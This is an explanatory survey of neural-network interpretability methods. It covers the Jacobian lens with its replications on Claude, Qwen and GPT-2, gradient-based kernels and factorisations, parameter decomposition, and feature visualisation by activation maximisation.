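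Another experiment tested whether the lens captures the part of a representation that affects the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They then split each direction into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, about as often as swapping the lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value throughout the network, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

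The swaps worked much less well for some kinds of concept. To test whether one swap would work across different questions, the researchers replaced "France" with "China", for example, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps of number words never succeeded. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common when the original concept had scored weakly in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens.

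In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, over a wide range of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the vectors for any tokens the model was about to output, because removing those could block the answer directly. Accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, but sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage were almost unaffected. The J-space therefore matters for some computations and not for others, and there is no rule yet for predicting which.

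### Current and later positions

Gurnee and colleagues also fitted versions of J that included only the effect on the current position or only the effects on later ones. They describe results across their variants as "fairly consistent". Nanda concludes from the same experiments that most of the full lens's advantage comes from later positions, because versions restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens. The two descriptions are compatible if the gap between the full lens and the logit lens was small. The current-position version may also be more useful than its score suggests, because the researchers told Nanda that it still gave better readouts than the logit lens before the late layers.

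Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how much each pair of positions contributes by computing the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one, which they call the pair's energy. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs held most of the energy. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

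They then refitted the lens with only some of the pairs, using 200 examples. They scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words, averaged over the same six kinds of task:

| Pairs of positions used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Current position only | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 |
| Highest-energy 20% | 22.1 |
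| Highest-energy 1% | 16.5 |

By this measure, the current position alone gives about 91% of the full lens's score, so later positions seem less important than Nanda's reading implies. However, Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens in the comparison. Keeping the highest-energy 20% improved the average, but the score for multi-step questions fell from 16.6 to 16.4. A lens also gets a higher count if it shows a word in more places, whether or not the model uses the word there.

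### Which directions survive averaging

An average of many Jacobians can behave quite differently from any one of them, so it is not obvious what the lens should find. Ostrow and colleagues addressed this question with a mathematical theory of the lens. Their version of J averages over a fixed number of later positions, and they describe every direction v at the source layer by three numbers:

- Magnitude, a(v), is the average length of the final layer's response to a small change along v.
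- Lag coherence, ρτ(v), measures how well the responses at different later positions agree. It is the length of the average response over positions divided by the average length, so it is 1 when all the responses are the same and 0 when they cancel.
- Context coherence, ρc(v), is the corresponding ratio across contexts, calculated after averaging over positions.

Multiplying the three together gives the length of Jv. The largest singular value of J is therefore

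σ₁(J) = max over v of a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v),

and each later singular vector maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

A small example shows how this changes the ranking. Suppose three perpendicular directions each affect a different entry of the final layer, and we average over three later positions:

| Direction | Response | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Product |
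|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the document | 3 at every position, in every context | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Type of word | 4, −4 and 4 at the three positions, in every context | 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Context-dependent feature | 4 at every position in three quarters of contexts, −4 in the rest | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The topic ranks first, although its response is the weakest, because its responses never cancel in the average. An average gradient outer product would rank it last, because squaring the responses removes their signs. The lens thus favours features that change slowly along the text and have the same effect in different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that this is why a concept the model has been told to concentrate on shows up in the lens while the model does something else.

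The theory borrows the finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the study of dynamical systems, where it measures how fast a small disturbance grows per step. If each layer counts as a step, a disturbance that grows eightfold over ten layers has an exponent of (ln 8)/10, or about 0.21. Averaging over positions filters out rapidly changing responses. For example, a response that rotates by 90 degrees at every token cancels over any four consecutive tokens. Weighting the positions to follow this rotation would preserve the response. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses weighted this way for fast-changing features such as syntax.

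The product formula is an identity that would hold even for an untrained network, so measurement is needed to show whether real models contain strong, coherent directions. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses halfway through four open language models and measured the leading directions on held-out text. In every model, these directions were more coherent than random ones. All three factors of the product also fell steadily down the ranking, although only the product should do so by construction. PCA and two methods for finding structure that persists over time gave much less orderly results. PCA did find directions with large magnitudes, and from about the sixth direction onwards it matched the lens in Qwen3-14B. The theory also predicted the order of features in small transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model.

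The fits used one dataset, one layer per model and one window of later positions, so the results may not hold for other choices. The theory also describes the singular vectors of J, whereas the J-space consists of sparse combinations of lens vectors. Each lens vector is a weighted sum of J's right singular vectors. Each weight is the singular value times the inner product of the matching left singular vector with the token's row of the unembedding matrix. A token therefore has a long lens vector if its row aligns with the left singular vectors of strong, coherent responses.

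### The lens as a regression

Yan and colleagues give another account, in which J approximates the best linear prediction of the average future output from the current activation. Their account relies on Stein's lemma: for normally distributed inputs, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its least-squares regression line. For example, both equal 3 for the function x³ when x is standard normal.

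Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in transformers are far from normally distributed, with some entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The average derivative and the regression slope can then differ greatly. For example, if x is 1 or −1 on 99% of inputs and 10 or −10 on the other 1%, with both signs equally common, the average derivative of x³ is about 6. The slope from regressing x³ on x is about 51, because the rare large values dominate the fit.

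Yan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the difference between the average Jacobian and the regression slope, which is zero when the inputs are normally distributed. They also report that, in Qwen3-8B, both this difference and the error from approximating a curved function with a straight line shrink towards the output. This could explain why the lens works poorly in early layers. It also makes their account more plausible near the output than in the layers where the lens differs most from its alternatives. The behaviour of the tuned lens, which uses regression, also suggests that regression and averaging the Jacobian are not interchangeable in practice, though the tuned lens predicts the next token rather than an average of future outputs.

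### Limits

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so longer words can appear as fragments. In one test, "black" appeared when a model was considering blackmail, and "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations just before it would appear in specially written passages, subtracted the average for other words and corrected for correlations between entries. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. On multi-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as the concepts became longer. However, the template lens requires a few hundred forward passes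 per word, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

The tokeniser therefore affects what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found four such tokens near the top of the list after ambiguous sentences, puns and lines of verse. Subtracting these tokens' lens vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun, but merely removing the vectors had little effect. These results are preliminary, and the tokens may accompany ambiguity without helping to resolve it.

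A word list also doesn't show how the model connects words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lists are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or J fails to read what they do contain. An experiment that did not use the lens gives some evidence of a real change at about that depth. It mixed the input embeddings of two country names. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The lens may still miss something in the earlier layers.

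The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by averaging can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance, because the three factors do not depend on variance. A small share is therefore not evidence against the lens, but it does mean the J-space leaves most of the activation undescribed.

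### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They left out the first four tokens of each prompt, whose activations were unusually large. The translation and misspelling tests replicated. Swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. Scores on the association test were low, but they counted it as a success because related words ranked high and they had accepted only one answer per prompt. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda attributes to either experimental error or a less capable model.

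The result for multi-step questions is harder to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept worked to some extent, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy, because a model might answer some of them by adding a general "capital city" direction to a "France" direction to get "Paris", without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. The clearest sign of multi-step reasoning in Claude was that swapping the intermediate concept works earlier than swapping the answer. The Qwen experiment did not reproduce this, though Nanda considers the paper's core claims replicated and finds the evidence from Claude persuasive.

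A separate test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. It mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own predicted next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million), with the remaining layer almost a tie. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of the initial 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved its average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43.

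The main result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' own finding that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The test did not look for intermediate concepts or swap lens vectors, so it does not contradict the results on Claude. In a second measurement, on GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically gave the next five tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage grew from the first of these tokens to the fifth. This is more of a problem for the lens, because one would expect averaging over later positions to help it predict tokens further ahead.

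GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues had noted works reasonably well on that model. If GPT-2's middle layers already use almost the same coordinates as its output, an averaged Jacobian has little to correct and may mostly add noise.

The GPT-2 experiment also showed that a ranking score can mislead. When only the largest 1% of J's entries were kept, the Jacobian lens won on this score at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by predicting common tokens whatever the input. Across all 60 prompts, this reduced lens gave only nine different top words, all of them generic filler.

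## Grouping examples by the gradients of the weights

All the methods so far differentiate with respect to an input or an activation and return directions in that space. An analyst can also differentiate with respect to the weights. These gradients may have millions of entries, so they are hard to read individually, but comparing them across examples is informative. Two examples count as similar if the same small weight changes would alter the network's outputs on both. The result is a pattern over examples, with one number for each, instead of a direction.

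### The empirical neural tangent kernel

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is the table of these similarities. For a network with one output f, the entry for examples x and z is the inner product of their weight gradients:

K(x, z) = sum over all weights w of ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(z)/∂w

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and computes a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x). With a = 1 and b = −1, the output is simply x. The gradient with respect to the input is 1 everywhere, so it gives no reason to separate one input from another. But positive inputs use only a and negative inputs use only b. For the inputs 1, 2, −1 and −3, the weight gradients are (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and the eNTK is:

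| | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **−1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **−3** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The eNTK's top eigenvector, (0, 0, 0.32, 0.95), has eigenvalue 10 and marks the negative inputs. The next, (0.45, 0.89, 0, 0), has eigenvalue 5 and marks the positive ones. Like a feature, an eigenvector assigns a number to every example, so Lin treats the leading eigenvectors as candidate features. A network that computed x with a single weight would have only one nonzero eigenvalue. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different eNTKs, depending on how their weights divide up the computation.

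To score a new example on an eigenvector, the analyst computes its similarity to each original example, multiplies each similarity by that example's entry in the eigenvector, and adds the results. The new input 5 has similarities 5, 10, 0 and 0, so it scores 0 on the first eigenvector and 11.2 on the second.

The full set of weight gradients is usually too large to store. For 1,000 examples, 100 million weights and 100 output classes, it would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Lanczos iteration avoids this, because it only needs to multiply the eNTK by a vector v with one entry per example. Each multiplication has two steps:

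1. Multiply each example's output by its entry in v, add the results, and backpropagate the sum to the weights. This gives one vector in weight space.
2. Compute how fast each example's output changes as the weights move along that vector. These rates are the entries of Kv.

Lanczos iteration makes all the vectors in the sequence perpendicular to each other and solves a small eigenvector problem in the space they span, whereas power iteration would keep only the latest vector. Lin runs 2k rounds to approximate the top k eigenvectors.

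### Which outputs and which weights

When a network has several outputs, each pair of examples has a similarity for every pair of outputs. The per-class eNTK keeps one output and has one row per example. The flattened eNTK combines all the outputs into one matrix, with a row for every combination of example and output.

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows how the per-class and flattened eNTKs can differ. If each feature has its own pair of weights leading into the plane, and only one feature is present at a time, then an example with the first feature has a nonzero gradient only for the first pair of weights. In the per-class eNTK for the first output, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue marks the examples that contain the first feature. The flattened eNTK has a matching eigenvector for each of the three features. If the features are equally common and equally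 strong, the three eigenvalues are equal, and a computer may return any mixture of the three eigenvectors.

The per-class version is a good choice when the analyst cares about a particular output or when each output has its own features. The flattened version suits features that affect many outputs, but each of its eigenvectors needs a further step to give one score per example. Its matrix is also very large for a language model. With 1,024 examples and the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, it would have 268 million rows. Lin instead uses the gradients of the final residual stream, which has 640 entries. After a correction for the unembedding matrix, this gives the same nonzero eigenvalues from a matrix with about 655,000 rows.

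Either version can also be layerwise, using only the weights in one layer or matrix. This shows which layer a feature belongs to and prevents layers with large gradients from dominating. Lin used layerwise kernels for a transformer without normalisation, where the layers' contributions differed by orders of magnitude.

At a single token position, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the gradient at the matrix's output and the activation at its input. In a layerwise kernel, the similarity of two examples is therefore the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their output gradients. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, so examples that PCA places close together can be almost unrelated in the eNTK. For the unembedding matrix in Lin's small transformer, the gradient factor is the same for every example, so the eigenvectors are those of PCA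 without subtracting the mean.

### Theory and conjecture

The theory of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, covers networks whose weights barely change during training, as happens in very wide networks with suitable starting weights. The output of such a network is almost linear in its weights, the kernel stays constant, and training with squared error gives the same predictions as kernel regression with that kernel.

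The theory also explains why large eigenvalues matter. At each step of gradient descent, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 5 halves the error at every step, so 0.1% of it remains after ten steps, compared with 90% for an eigenvalue of 0.1.

Most networks of interest are outside this regime. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that theorists define feature learning as a change in the kernel during training, so by that definition the theory is exact only when a network learns no features. Lin therefore calls the use of eNTK eigenvectors as features an empirical conjecture. So far, they have been found to match known features in networks trained on modular addition and most grammatical features in Gemma-3-270M better than PCA does. This evidence is correlational, because Lin did not test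 whether changing the network along these patterns alters its behaviour.

An eigenvector may also reflect the data or the architecture. In the two-weight example, the table is the same for any values of a and b, so an untrained network would give the same two groups. Comparing the trained network's kernel with the kernel at the start of training can reveal such cases.

### Clustering the gradients

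A simpler approach is to cluster examples with similar weight gradients. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, trace this approach to Michaud et al. (2023) and Marks et al. (2024). The idea is that a model consists of internal modules, and that each module has a detectable effect on the gradients of the examples that use it.

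Clustering puts each example in exactly one group, so it suits a modular network only if each example uses a single module. A sentence with several plausible continuations probably uses more than one. For example, if some gradients lie along (1, 0) and others along (0, 1), an example that uses both modules might have the gradient (0.7, 0.7). Adding it to the first cluster pulls that cluster's average away from the module's true direction. The earlier studies therefore used only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, which biased their results towards simple linguistic behaviours.

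The gradient of one answer's log probability is also limited, because it shows only what affects that answer. Suppose a model gives four answers equal probability. Raising one weight shifts probability from the second answer to the first, and raising another shifts it from the fourth to the third. The gradient of any one answer's log probability is then nonzero for only one of the two weights.

### Factorising Fisher matrices

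Matena and Raffel, who revised their paper in June 2026, address both problems. They describe each example by its Fisher matrix F, which is the average outer product of the log-probability gradient with itself over all possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each answer. A small weight change δ changes the model's probabilities by approximately ½δᵀFδ, measured by KL divergence. In the four-answer example, F has 0.5 on its diagonal for each weight and zeros elsewhere, so it reflects the effect of both weights.

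Their method is non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (NPEFF). It approximates the Fisher matrix Fᵢ of every example i using a shared set of weight-space vectors h:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ‖², with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The coefficient Wᵢⱼ measures how much component j contributes to example i. An example can have several components, and components need not be perpendicular. The coefficients are non-negative, so components cannot cancel each other. Any two perpendicular directions would fit the Fisher matrix in the four-answer example equally well, but other examples that use only one of the weights would determine which two to choose.

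For a model with 360 million weights, one Fisher matrix would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so the method stores only the weighted gradients that generate it, after a random projection compresses each gradient to 8,192 or 16,192 numbers. It then alternates between updating the coefficients and the vectors. The coefficients stay fixed for the first 1,000 steps, because updating them while the vectors are still random can set them permanently to zero.

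The main tests used the 360-million-parameter version of the language model SmolLM2 on film-review sentiment, question topics, customer requests and trivia. The top examples for one component were all questions about how to lose weight quickly, and those for another were all questions about the year someone died. Human evaluators saw a definite or possible theme in 78% of the components for question topics and 90% of those for trivia, compared with 3% and 1% of random groups.

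A second test counted the components whose top 16 examples shared a correct label but not a prediction. Such a component could be a clue to the right answer that other influences sometimes override. On the customer requests, which have 151 classes, 20.5% of NPEFF components passed, compared with 6.3% of sparse autoencoder directions and none of the gradient clusters. The clusters had little chance of passing because they were formed using the gradient of the predicted answer. On question topics, only 1.9% of NPEFF components passed, though this was still the highest share of the methods tested.

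A variant that needs less computation factorises the outer product of that single gradient instead of the full Fisher matrix. With two classes, this loses no information, because the probability-weighted gradients of the two log probabilities sum to zero and so lie along the same line. The variant scored 14.6% on sentiment, compared with 15.0% for the full method, but only 1.8% on the 151 classes.

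To test whether the components affect behaviour, Matena and Raffel moved the weights along each component's vector. They first had to undo the random projection, using a method that assumes each vector involves few weights. They also removed the vector's overlap with other components. The model's predictions changed 12 to 45 times as much on a component's top examples as on random ones, depending on the task. These examples were not unusually sensitive to weight changes in general. Gradient clusters gave ratios of 4 to 33. They tried both signs of each vector and reported the larger ratio, which favours all the methods somewhat. The results provide causal evidence, which the eNTK studies lack, but do not show what algorithm the weights carry out.

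The components also helped explain why examples in a prompt improve performance. SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of the film reviews correctly without examples and 91.6% with six. Matena and Raffel built a simple classifier from the model's components when its prompt had no examples, using true labels to assign components to classes. This classifier was 88.7% accurate and agreed with the six-example model on 89.0% of reviews. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reweighting influences the model already had. A classifier built from gradient clusters was 84.8% accurate, so this finding does not depend entirely on the new factorisation.

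The analyst must still choose how many components to fit, and there is no single correct number. With more components, general behaviours split into narrower ones.

### Splitting gradients into sparse parts

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) also describes each example by a few shared directions in weight space. Its method, L3D, pairs each example with another chosen at random, measures the difference between the two outputs, and differentiates this difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of directions such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient.

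L3D was tested on the model of Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. The summed outer products in activation space could not separate these features, but L3D recovered all five, with directions almost parallel to the true ones. The task is easier in weight space because each feature has its own weights, even though the features overlap in the activations.

Chrisman and colleagues therefore built a harder model in which the features shared weights. It multiplied ten inputs by a matrix of known coefficients, and L3D again found one direction per input. The coefficients the researchers read from these directions matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. In a deeper network that squared each of five inputs, L3D found the right five parts but left 32% of the gradient unexplained, probably because they allowed too few parts per example.

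They also split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model into 100 parts. One part affected predictions after "Once upon" and another after "Thank". This decomposition had a 40% reconstruction error, and the researchers themselves judged the parts' themes, without a random control.

### Splitting the weights themselves

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D reconstructs gradients, whereas parameter decomposition reconstructs the weights. Parameter decomposition writes the network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. The first version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It keeps the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

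On the model with five features in two dimensions, the components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true directions but were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of which adds an input to its ReLU. The method found a component for each function, including when the neurons were spread over two layers, though some components also contained part of a second function.

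This version takes a lot of memory and computation because every component is as large as the network, and the analyst must guess how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) avoids both problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small function to predict how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. The output must stay the same while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so a piece can have low importance only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged.

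On the five-feature model, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the length error fell below 1%. The method also decomposed a version with an extra identity matrix in the middle, finding five pieces for the features and two for the identity matrix. The earlier method could not decompose this version.

The two methods disagreed about one matrix in the network that computes 100 functions. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components. For the matrix leading out, the earlier method found about one component per function, while the newer one found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a poor choice of how many components to keep, but their own method also found about one component per function when the penalty on importance was too high. They had not known in advance which answer was right, so the toy model did not test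 either method against known structure for this matrix.

Removing pieces at random can also miss the combination whose removal does the most damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore use gradient ascent to search for harmful combinations, and train the pieces to withstand them. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and an average token position needed 205 of them. Some pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. The researchers also used their analysis to edit by hand how the model predicted emotions.

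Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The model also withstood only a limited search for harmful ways to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of gradient ascent and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the result at 160 steps shows that some combinations of these pieces could not be removed without greatly changing the predictions.

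## Feature visualisation by activation maximisation

The methods described so far return directions, groups of examples or pieces of weights, and somebody still has to work out what each one responds to. Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009. For networks that process images, it can help with this work by producing a picture.

### The algorithm

Later studies have mostly tested the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*:

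1. Choose a target, such as a neuron, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the image), a class score or any direction at a layer.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Shift, resize and rotate the image slightly at random, run it through the network, and backpropagate from the target to the image.
4. Move the image a small step along the gradient, keeping the network's weights fixed.
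5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, here 2,560 times.

When the target is a class, maximising its raw score usually gives clearer images than maximising its probability. Suppose the scores for "husky", "wolf" and "cat" are 1, 0 and 0, which gives "husky" a probability of 58%. Lowering the other two scores to −5 raises this to 99.5%, even though the "husky" score is still 1.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied a similar procedure to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the "ladybug" class, all four produced red and black spotted patterns. The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear outlines.

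Each run finds only one maximum, which can give a misleading impression of what a unit detects. For one unit in Inception V1, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, with a penalty for similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the common element was a fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the penalty can add unrelated details to make the images differ.

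### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

Without the random changes in step 3 or some other constraint, the result is usually a dense, fine pattern that people can't interpret. For example, suppose a unit takes four neighbouring pixels as input, with weights (3, −1, 3, −1). Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so on real data the unit mostly measures brightness. A uniform patch (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a response of 4, while stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) give 8. The gradient is (3, −1, 3, −1) for every input, which equals the uniform patch plus twice the stripes. Ascent therefore adds mostly stripes, even if the training photographs contained almost none.

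Real networks behave similarly. Zhu and Cangelosi note that natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image, while a network's gradients often have large high-frequency components. The architecture contributes to these components. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time reads every other pixel twice and the rest once, so backpropagation creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah and colleagues considered layers with such filters an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

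The AGOP of this unit would contain the stripes too, unless the analyst weighted it by the data's covariance.

### What each constraint changes

A frequency penalty changes which image scores highest. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With squared differences, it lowers the stripes' score by 12 points, from 8 to −4, and leaves the uniform patch's score at 4. But it also lowers the score of a sharp edge such as (−1, −1, 1, 1) by 4 points, even when the unit being studied detects edges. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect.

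Random transformations favour patterns that still activate the unit after a small change. If the stripes shift by one pixel, the unit's response goes from 8 to −8, so its average over the two positions is zero. The uniform patch gives a response of 4 in both positions. Averaging over shifts removes the stripes without penalising all fine detail, but it also hides any real sensitivity to exact position.

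Optimising in Fourier space means adjusting the strength of each frequency instead of each pixel. Scaling down the high frequencies makes them grow more slowly. In the four-pixel example, an ordinary step adds twice as much stripe as brightness. With the stripe coordinate scaled down by a factor of ten, the same rule adds 50 times as much brightness as stripe. The unit's response to any image is unchanged, so a long enough search could still reach the stripes. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima.

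A stricter version, from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), fixes the strength of every frequency at a value typical of natural images. The optimiser can change only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear in the image.

Learned priors restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. *DEXTER* (2025) guides the search with a diffusion model and scores 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for an early method with simple penalties. This score doesn't measure whether the details are faithful to the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases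 too.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, instead replace the gradient in step 4. They hold gates, normalisation factors and attention weights fixed during backpropagation, as the detached Jacobian does. They also soften on-off switches such as the ReLU, so that a unit just below zero still passes some signal back. Ten steps towards "ostrich" from ordinary photographs added recognisable necks, eyes and beaks without an image prior. In a comparison on the classifier ResNet-50, ordinary gradient steps with the same settings produced mostly noise. However, the softened step no longer follows the true gradient of the unit's response, so a clearer image may not show more accurately what the unit responds to.

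### Choosing what to visualise

Activation maximisation describes a direction that the analyst has already chosen, so it cannot discover new ones. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". They found that random directions in a layer often gave interpretable images, though less often than single neurons did, so a clear image is weak evidence that the network uses the direction.

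Recent studies often use another method to choose the direction. *SALVE* (2025) uses activation maximisation to illustrate features that a sparse autoencoder has found in an image classifier. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same in a biomedical model, with a penalty that favours dark backgrounds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activations of the neurons that contributed to a prediction. A probe can also supply the direction, as in *Probing the Probes* (2025). The leading eigenvector of an AGOP or a singular vector of a Jacobian would work equally well. However, the search will return an image even if the direction is an arbitrary mixture of features.

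### Language models

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, which is possible for the brightness of a pixel but not for a word. A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer, and an analyst can optimise this vector instead. However, the optimised vector may not match any real token.

One solution is to make the search end at real words. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax method on a small model of images and language. This method gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, adds random noise, and gradually sharpens the weights until one word has almost all the weight. The result is readable, but the search cannot end at an input between words.

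Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues removed this restriction in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023). They studied BERT, an early transformer language model, and optimised a single input position between fixed markers for the start and end of the text. The input could be any weighted mixture of the 30,522 vocabulary entries, including negative weights. They ran 5,000 optimisation steps for each of 924 neurons, spread evenly over the 12 layers.

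The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, produced an average of 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised inputs were also unlike any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word's embedding was 0.12, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

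Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words are not faithful descriptions of BERT's neurons. The second and third results support this more strongly than the first. BERT never receives inputs like the optimised ones, so the value of 42.5 may be weak evidence of what a neuron does on real text. The researchers acknowledge that their inputs may be equivalent to the noise patterns in images, and in early experiments penalties brought the inputs closer to words. They also tested only single words, so a neuron that responds to a phrase or a grammatical context would have looked uninterpretable.

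Groups of neurons gave more readable results. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word, and maximised their average activation. The nearest word to the optimised input was the original word in 67% of cases with 250 neurons, but never with ten. The researchers used the word itself to choose each group, so the results show that the search can recover a word from enough neurons selected for it, but not that BERT stores words in groups of this size.

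The Jacobian lens avoids the problem of unreadable inputs because it does not search for an input.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

An accurate picture of what a unit detects should help people predict how the unit responds to new images. Two studies from before 2025 tested this on Inception V1, using images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing natural photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster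 with natural photographs. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 confirmed the result. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they were still more accurate with natural photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (65%).

The task may have favoured natural photographs, because participants could match them to the new photographs by general resemblance. Supporters of synthetic images also argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces in photographs, but an optimised image might show only the eyes.

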